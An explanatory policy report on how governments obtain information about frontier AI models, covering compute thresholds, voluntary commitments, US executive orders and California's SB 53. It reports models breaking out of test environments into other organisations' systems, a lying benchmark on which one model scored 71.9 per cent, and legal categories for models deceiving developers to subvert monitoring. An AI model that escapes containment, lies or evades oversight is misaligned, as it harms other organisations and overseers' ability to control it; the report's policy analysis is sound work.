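# What governments learn from mandatory transparency reports on frontier AI models

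## What is frontier AI transparency reporting, and why do governments want it?

In frontier AI transparency reporting, developers of the most capable AI models tell the public and governments in writing what those models can do, what severe harm they could contribute to, and how the developers limit that harm. Developers began reporting voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have since required it by law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study of the three state laws. The European Union asks for similar documents under its AI Act. Some of these documents are public, while others go only to a government agency.

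A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, where "general-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software and answer a chemistry question. The set of frontier models keeps changing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples as of March 2025, and newer models have long since overtaken both. A statute that listed models by name would be out of date within months, so legislators needed a rule for identifying them.

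### Counting compute

The rule they settled on counts the arithmetic used to make a model. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, software runs text through the model in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs used in training is the model's training compute.

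For a language model there is a handy approximation. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for predicting how models improve with scale, puts the cost at about two operations per parameter per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out the correction. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

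Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware they used. For each stage of training, they multiply the number of chips by the seconds the chips ran, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed it reached in practice, then add the stages together. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the Thomson family of models, does this calculation in the form used for the EU's rules and gives 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model. The calculation involves some judgement. If the developers had assumed that their chips ran at a flat 30 per cent of top speed, instead of using measured values, the figure would have been less than half as large.

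The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk (its term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause) once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold is ten times higher. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that California's total includes the initial long training run as well as later fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward.

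Lawmakers in Sacramento and Brussels use compute as a stand-in for capability, largely because a developer can estimate it while budgeting, before the model exists. Test results come only after training, and user numbers only after release, which Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls too late to catch potential dangers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore treats the threshold as a way to find models that deserve a closer look, and says later tests should determine the safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues are more skeptical of compute but similarly argue that if legislators use it at all, it should be as an easy first filter.

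A threshold based on training compute misses some risky models. Singer and Phillips-Robins point to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in 2025 fell below California's threshold even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Developers also get more from a given amount of training than they used to, and they can improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, found no regime that imposes a duty based on the computing a model does after training.

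*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it compared rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Governments therefore initially depend on a company's own count to determine whether it has to report. In principle, an outsider such as the owner of the data centre could confirm the figure.

### The information gap

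Governments want the reports because developers know things that nobody else does. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this stays inside the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers also hold the logs of what has gone wrong, and they have models that outsiders cannot use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that a model kept for research or operations inside a company may be more capable than anything it has released. Officials cannot get around this by building their own copy, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

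An official can open a public chatbot, but will probably use it for routine work such as summarising consultation responses. The developer has also trained that product to refuse dangerous requests, and has often added filters to catch what the training misses. Even months of routine use will therefore teach the official very little about what the same model might do if a determined expert turned its safeguards off and gave it software tools.

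Claude Mythos Preview is an example of what can sit in the gap. In April 2026 its developer, Anthropic, announced that it would offer the model only to selected partners. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, described it as a general-purpose model similar to the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic had spent several weeks using it to search for security flaws, and reported finding thousands that were unknown to the software's makers, many of them critical, in every major operating system. Nobody had trained the model for this, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

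A civil servant who used an ordinary Claude model every day would have had no idea that Mythos had this capability. Officials could read about it because Anthropic published a report on the model while withholding the model from release, but they had to wait until the company was ready to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which was before outsiders had heard of it.

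### The documents, and the tests behind them

Four kinds of document are meant to narrow the gap. Their names and details differ between jurisdictions, but each kind serves much the same purpose in all of them.

| Document | What it contains | When it appears | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks | Standing document, revised from time to time | Anyone |
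| Transparency report, usually called a system card or model card | A particular model's intended uses, test results and safeguards | When the model comes out | Anyone, though the developer may black out sensitive parts |
| Confidential filing | In California, a summary of risks from internal use; in the EU, a Model Report on a model's systemic risks | Periodically in California; for each covered model in the EU | California's Office of Emergency Services (OES); the European Commission's AI Office |
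| Incident notice | An account of a serious failure or harm | Within a deadline after the event | The same two agencies |

Some documents are published and others kept confidential because publication has both benefits and risks. Bommasani and colleagues favour publication in many cases, because agencies have few staff and journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm. The case for publication is weaker for details of a live security weakness or a company's research plans. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public high-level summaries and sharing sensitive details with regulators or trusted outside reviewers.

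Most of the information in these documents about a model's abilities comes from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified task, such as finding flaws in a piece of software or guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. An evaluation's result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails when asked once may succeed with better instructions, access to tools, repeated attempts or a little extra training.

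Developers then compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company has promised in its safety framework to add stronger safeguards. In early 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That May, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, the company added the corresponding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It was useful to publish this cautious decision, but readers of the system card still did not learn whether the model had reached the threshold.

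### "Trust but verify"

The California Report makes the fullest American argument for reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked three senior academics and policy experts to lead a study of what the state should do instead. Their group published the final report in June 2025.

The case for transparency reporting starts from what researchers call the evidence dilemma. If a government regulates a new technology before understanding it, the rules may be useless or harmful. If it waits for firm evidence, the technology may cause damage before it acts. Bommasani and colleagues propose easing this dilemma with policies that first generate evidence. They argue that the state should require frontier developers to share what they know because they hold "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Companies already produce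 much of this material for their own use, which keeps the cost of reporting down, and the state can use what it learns to write more specific rules later.

The paper describes three uses for the information inside government. Officials who buy AI systems need it for due diligence. Policymakers need it to judge whether developers' existing precautions are enough or whether the law should demand more. Enforcement officials have limited staff and can focus on the right companies only if they know how each one behaves.

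The case for verifying AI developers' claims rests on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for campaigns to spread doubt. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI developers, and some people who commented on their draft objected that AI companies publish safety reports voluntarily, which tobacco companies never did. That is a fair objection about conduct, but even an honest company is a poor sole source when it alone holds the evidence and has a financial stake in how others interpret it.

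Another reason for outside checks is that developers can disclose only what they know, and the technology is so new that they do not know everything about their own models. The California Report therefore describes transparency as insufficient on its own and pairs it with independent testing, legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

Some scholars fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish at length but change nothing. Others worry that publication gives away trade secrets, helps attackers or amounts to speech compelled by the state. Bommasani and colleagues answer the second group by arguing that the industry is still so opaque that companies could disclose much more with little harm to anyone. They answer the first by proposing public disclosure against clear standards, along with a plan for using the information. Such a plan is hard to carry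 out, and that responsibility falls on governments rather than companies.

California passed its reporting law, SB 53, within months of the study. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the law a critical first step and says it should not be the last. Further measures may come soon. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories among the proposals. Disclosure was meant to supply the evidence for such decisions.

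### Five tests of a usable report

The Californian argument depends on whether officials can learn from the reports what a model can do, or only what its developer chose to say. Even if developers answer every question truthfully, officials might be no better able to act. A report has to pass five tests to be usable.

1. It has to be complete. That means the unwelcome results as well as the good ones, and the models a company runs internally as well as those it sells. Charnock and colleagues note that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what information about internal deployment developers should disclose.

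2. It has to be comparable with other reports. In the frameworks collected by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI sorted dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical", Anthropic used numbered safety levels, and xAI set its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks. An official reading all three would struggle to say which company had the more dangerous model.

3. It has to be timely. A report that arrives after a model has spent months at work inside the company, or after its successor has replaced it, describes a situation that no longer exists.

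4. It has to be checkable. Somebody other than the developer must be able to confirm the important statements, whether by running the test again, examining the records or questioning the staff who did the work.

5. It has to be relevant to a decision. A benchmark score may be accurate and prompt and still be useless to an official who must decide whether to buy the model, tighten a rule or open an investigation. For that, the official needs to know what the score implies about harm in the world, and what result would have led the developer to act differently.

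## What did governments receive from voluntary commitments?

From 2023 onwards, governments tried to get developers to promise the reporting they had been doing voluntarily. These promises usually came with a public announcement but carried no penalty. The results are a useful baseline for the newer laws because companies at the time largely decided for themselves what to report, when, and which models to include.

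### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, President Joe Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed up on 12 September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

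Each company made eight promises, two of which concerned information. According to the White House announcement that September, companies would report publicly on their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use". They would also share information on managing risks with governments, civil society, academics and one another. This second promise covered best practices, attempts to get around safeguards, and technical collaboration. It did not require companies to send an agency a particular model's test results, and it set no deadline.

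The longer text of the July commitments also narrowed their scope. Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a cheaper or weaker model without having to report on it, and the company itself judged whether a model was above the threshold. This clause attracted little attention until 2025.

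Some of the promises called for outside testing, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Governments received mostly system cards, the same ones the public could read. The commitments were not the only reason companies published these cards, since OpenAI had published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed. Even after signing, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card until August. Governments got something more useful from a separate arrangement that same month, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examine major new models before release.

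### Fifteen months of compulsory reporting

The Biden administration had described the commitments as a bridge to government action. That action came on 30 October 2023, when Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which included the first US requirement to report on frontier models.

A president needs statutory authority for such a demand, and Biden used the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct parts of industry for national defence. One provision lets the government require companies to provide information so that it can assess the country's industrial base. The Commerce Department had long used this power to survey defence suppliers. Biden's order required the department to use it on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use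 foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety.

Until the department wrote a more detailed definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A lower threshold of 10²³ covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, so the main threshold was aimed at the next generation of models and not at anything on sale. Companies above it had to send the government:

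- their current and planned training activities, and the security measures protecting them
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected those weights from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour, along with the steps taken in response

The tests had to cover whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

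In principle, this was a better source of information than any system card. It covered models that companies were still training or only planning to train, so officials could have learned of a dangerous ability months before release. It also covered security against theft, which companies have good reason not to describe in public.

The reporting requirement in Biden's executive order was barely put into practice. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a rule that September requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Opponents argued that Biden had stretched a law about wartime production to cover ordinary commercial research, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and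 Security* (2026) still describes Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

The department did not publish the companies' answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the only compulsory federal channel gave officials any information they could not have read in a system card.

### Seoul and Hiroshima

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A few more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model.

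Signatories also promised to tell the public how they applied the frameworks, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They were to share more sensitive details with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate", and each company decided what was appropriate, as it did under the White House commitments.

The Seoul commitments led more companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs, but Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others published their first ones around the time of the Paris deadline. Several signatories published nothing in time. The frameworks helped officials, who could now read in advance what a company said it would treat as too dangerous and compare that with what it did.

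The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began under Japan's leadership in 2023, produced a code of conduct for AI developers that October. For more than a year, nobody had a regular way to find out who followed it. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened a standard questionnaire. In April it published the first 20 or so responses, from organisations as varied as OpenAI and Japanese telecoms companies.

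The questionnaire gave every company the same questions in the same order, which no earlier scheme had done. But the questions concern the organisation rather than any particular model, so an official can learn that a company carries out red-team tests before release, but not what the testers found in its latest model. Companies also write their own answers and can keep them as general as they like.

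### Late cards and a missed threshold

By the spring of 2025, the leading developers had made overlapping promises to publish, but no federal rule required them to keep those promises. Several releases that year showed how loosely the promises could be interpreted.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April and a fuller account later that month. By then the public had been using the model for weeks, and calling the release experimental did not change any risk it posed. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring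 them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without publishing a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it posted some safety test results on a new web page and pointed out that the model did not surpass its o3 model in intelligence. This position was defensible under the 2023 scope clause, but it meant that only the people who had tested GPT-4.1 could judge whether it was too weak to need a report.

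The conduct of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to defend. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, reports that xAI met the Seoul deadline of February 2025 with a draft consisting largely of placeholders. xAI published the fuller version in August, six months late. In between, it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, and published the model card only some weeks later.

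xAI's August framework contained a numerical limit that an outsider could check, which was rare. It barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tries to separate lying from being wrong. Testers first ask a model neutral questions to establish what it believes. They then put it in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide, and count how often it contradicts its stated belief.

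A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. This is partly reasonable, since a test built around publicity and politics may not reveal much about a tool that mostly edits files. But the limit was meant to guard against loss of control, and Gallagher argues that this risk is, if anything, greater in a model that acts on its own inside a computer system. An exemption for coding tools would also have been more credible if xAI had written it into the framework in August, before it had a failing score to explain. The next xAI model to attract attention on this measure, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit.

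xAI did publish the score that embarrassed it, which is why anyone knows about the episode. Disclosure worked in that narrow sense, and then nothing happened, because no government had a role in enforcing the limit.

These incentives affect careful companies too. Holden Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's original safety framework, which he helped design, created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have meant slowing down while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, and he may well be right. But an official who read that a model fell below a threshold would still want to know how close the decision was, and none of the voluntary schemes required a company to explain that.

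### Early access on unpublished terms

The Trump administration revoked Biden's order and largely left AI companies alone in its first year. It changed course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its ability to find security flaws. In May the government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Officials acknowledged in The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) that these were renegotiated versions of Biden-era arrangements.

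A broader executive order followed on 2 June. Trump had called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared that an earlier version would slow American companies down, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. The length of the review was one point of dispute. CGTN (2026) reported that an early draft allowed up to 90 days and that companies wanted 14. The final order specified 30.

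Under the order, the government develops a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability, which companies may use to assess their models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, defines which models are covered. Developers may then give agencies and selected "trusted partners" in the private sector early access for up to 30 days before release, so that the partners can fix weaknesses the model might expose. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance.

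This gives officials access to the model itself, which a written report cannot do. They can put their own questions to it instead of relying on the developer's choice of tests. But the scheme is much narrower than Biden's reporting duty. It concentrates on cybersecurity, while the earlier duty also covered biological weapons and self-copying. It also starts shortly before release instead of during training. The White House stressed the scheme's limits in a statement quoted by O'Brien, saying it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

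On 4 August, White House officials went through a draft of their AI model evaluation framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan (2026) reported that smaller AI developers were also unhappy.

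In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organisations asked the president to release the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but argued that the standards and procedures should not. They said that terms known only to the largest companies could give those companies an advantage, and that Congress would struggle to write sensible rules without seeing the ones already in use. The signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, which rarely agree about regulation.

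The scheme may also not feel entirely voluntary to a company deciding whether to offer its next model for review. In June the government had placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until the company worked with officials to strengthen the models' security. Forlini describes the controls as effectively taking the models off the market. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the NSA's wide discretion could be used against companies in dispute with the government.

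### The accord of September 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of Palantir attended the event but did not sign (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

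The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, set out by Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
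2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has no enforcement mechanism. Zuckerberg, who had circulated the first draft, told reporters that the accord was only a start. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the voluntary approach, saying that the technology had overtaken Congress's earlier legislative proposals and that consensus was hard to reach.

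Two months later, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines. Each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The companies would set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

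The accord's promise of an outside auditor goes further than the 2023 commitments, which mentioned independent experts only as participants in testing. But all four layers report to the company's own board. The accord could therefore make the companies safer while leaving the government no better informed, unless the companies choose to share what the auditors find.

### What voluntary reporting could not do

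The system cards and safety frameworks that state and European lawmakers now require already existed as voluntary documents. Companies had staff who knew how to write them, and 12 developers published or updated frameworks in 2025 alone. Gallagher, who does not favor self-regulation, concedes that there was a reasonable case for letting companies lead because conventional regulation could not keep pace. Building on the industry's existing approach was also the only way to get a law passed, since legislators starting from nothing in 2025 would probably still be debating what a safety framework should contain.

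The voluntary scheme had no way to settle disagreements about what a company had promised. Google decided that an experimental release did not need a model card, OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and xAI decided that a limit on lying did not cover a coding tool. All three may have been sincere, but no official had the authority to overrule them or demand the missing documentation, and critics could do little more than write open letters. Watchdogs have since accused developers of breaching California's SB 53, and the state's attorney general can take such a charge to court.

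## What must developers report under US state law?

California was the first state to require these previously voluntary documents by law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). In the bill's opening findings, legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but objected that not every company reported consistently or in enough detail. They concluded that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". New York and Illinois have since copied most of California's wording.

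### Who has to report

SB 53 sorts developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or has started training one and intends to pass that figure. It is also a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short factual notice with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, publicly summarise its risk assessments, and send OES confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

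Because the upper tier depends on revenue, a start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train a model as capable as anyone's and still have only the basic duties. Legislators accepted this gap because they did not want to burden smaller companies, and wrote that they might need to pass another law. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether an outsider could verify that a company is covered.

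Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
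- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Developers do not have to count harm from information available elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The exclusion for public information gives developers considerable discretion, because much of the advice a model might give about a pathogen is also in textbooks and journals, and the developer is the first to judge whether its model adds anything dangerous.

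### The published safety framework

A large frontier developer must publish its framework on its website. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds the company uses to assess its models, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews these measures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The company must also explain how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, responds to incidents, and handles the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The remaining subjects are technical standards, internal governance, and the rules for updating the framework.

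The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Under this rule, xAI could still have exempted its coding model from the limit on lying, but it would have had to put the exemption in its framework and publish a reason. However, officials may only learn of such a change afterwards, since a company could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new wording, and publish its justification a few weeks later.

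Developers may black out parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not give OES a right to ask for that text. It would probably come out only if the attorney general sued or an employee disclosed it.

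### The transparency report at release

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The state and the public read the same document, which the developer may redact on the same grounds as its framework. A developer that already publishes a system card can include the required information there.

A smaller frontier developer's report must include seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These items do not necessarily show whether the model is dangerous.

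A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework for that model. These are the parts a government can use, but the developer only has to provide summaries and may lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part.

A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless it does so mainly to get help developing or evaluating the model. This definition settles some of the arguments of 2025. A developer must report on a model that the public can use even if it calls the release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It must also report on a model released only to selected customers if they use it for their own work.

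OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would now depend on its training compute and not on how intelligent OpenAI considered it.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

Internal use does not count as deployment, so a company can use a model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large frontier developers to confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs OES in writing of another "reasonable schedule".

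The word "any" weakens this duty, because a company that made no assessment during the quarter has nothing to summarise. The company's framework must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the company must follow that framework, but it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them. The statute does not require the summary to name the models in use, describe what they can do, or state how many staff or automated agents use them.

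OES must limit access to staff who need the information. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets journalists and citizens request government documents. The redaction rules cover only documents that a developer publishes, so they do not apply to the summaries. They would make little difference anyway, because the developer writes the summaries and decides what to include.

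Even other parts of the government may not see these summaries. SB 53 explicitly allows OES and the attorney general to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. A legislator deciding whether to regulate internal use might therefore not have access to the only state documents on the subject.

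### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or another public safety agency instead of OES.

The statute lists four kinds of incident:

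| Critical safety incident | Must someone have died or been injured? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | Not necessarily: more than $1 billion in property damage from a listed kind of incident is enough |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Yes |
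| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | No |

Only the last entry gives the state a warning before serious harm has occurred. It applies only if the model deceived its own developer, the deception served to defeat controls or monitoring, and the episode shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The developer decides whether these conditions are met before it files anything.

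The other entries exclude events that most officials would want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. A model that escaped its test environment and broke into another company's computers could also go unreported, unless it deceived its developer in the process or caused harm on a very large scale. This problem has already arisen, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

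The whistleblower rules in the same bill define critical safety incidents more broadly, so that a theft of weights counts if it leads to property damage or loss. That definition helps determine which employees have protection, but it does not change what companies must report.

The OES form has four parts: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A company can amend its report as it learns more. Members of the public can submit reports through the same channel, but OES only has to review those from developers.

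Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. Instead, starting in 2027, OES will publish an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If only two or three companies file reports in a year, OES may find it hard to include much detail without identifying them.

### How the state can enforce the law

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large frontier developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

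The duty to follow the framework is the biggest change from the voluntary period. The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for breaking its published framework, as well as for a false statement, a missing document or an unreported incident. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A penalty of that size is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. The text does not specify whether a breach lasting 90 days counts as one violation or 90.

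Only the attorney general can bring a case for these penalties, so a customer, competitor or campaign group that spots a breach can only complain. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident has broken SB 53, but the state would need another legal basis to fine it.

Outsiders will struggle to prove that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but employees are more likely to know. SB 53 therefore protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over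 retaliation and shows that their report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The protected group is small, so an engineer who works on something else and happens to see a falsified result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### No standard for testing

California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk and to describe and follow their own methods. The state can punish a developer for lying about its tests, but the law does not set a standard for them. The developer chooses the questions, the effort it puts into eliciting the model's abilities, the capability threshold and the safeguards.

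Suppose one company spends three months with virologists trying to get dangerous help from its model, while another gives its model a multiple-choice test over a weekend. Both conclude that their models fall below their thresholds for biological risk. If they followed their frameworks and summarised the work honestly, both have complied, and the state would receive two similar statements supported by very different amounts of evidence.

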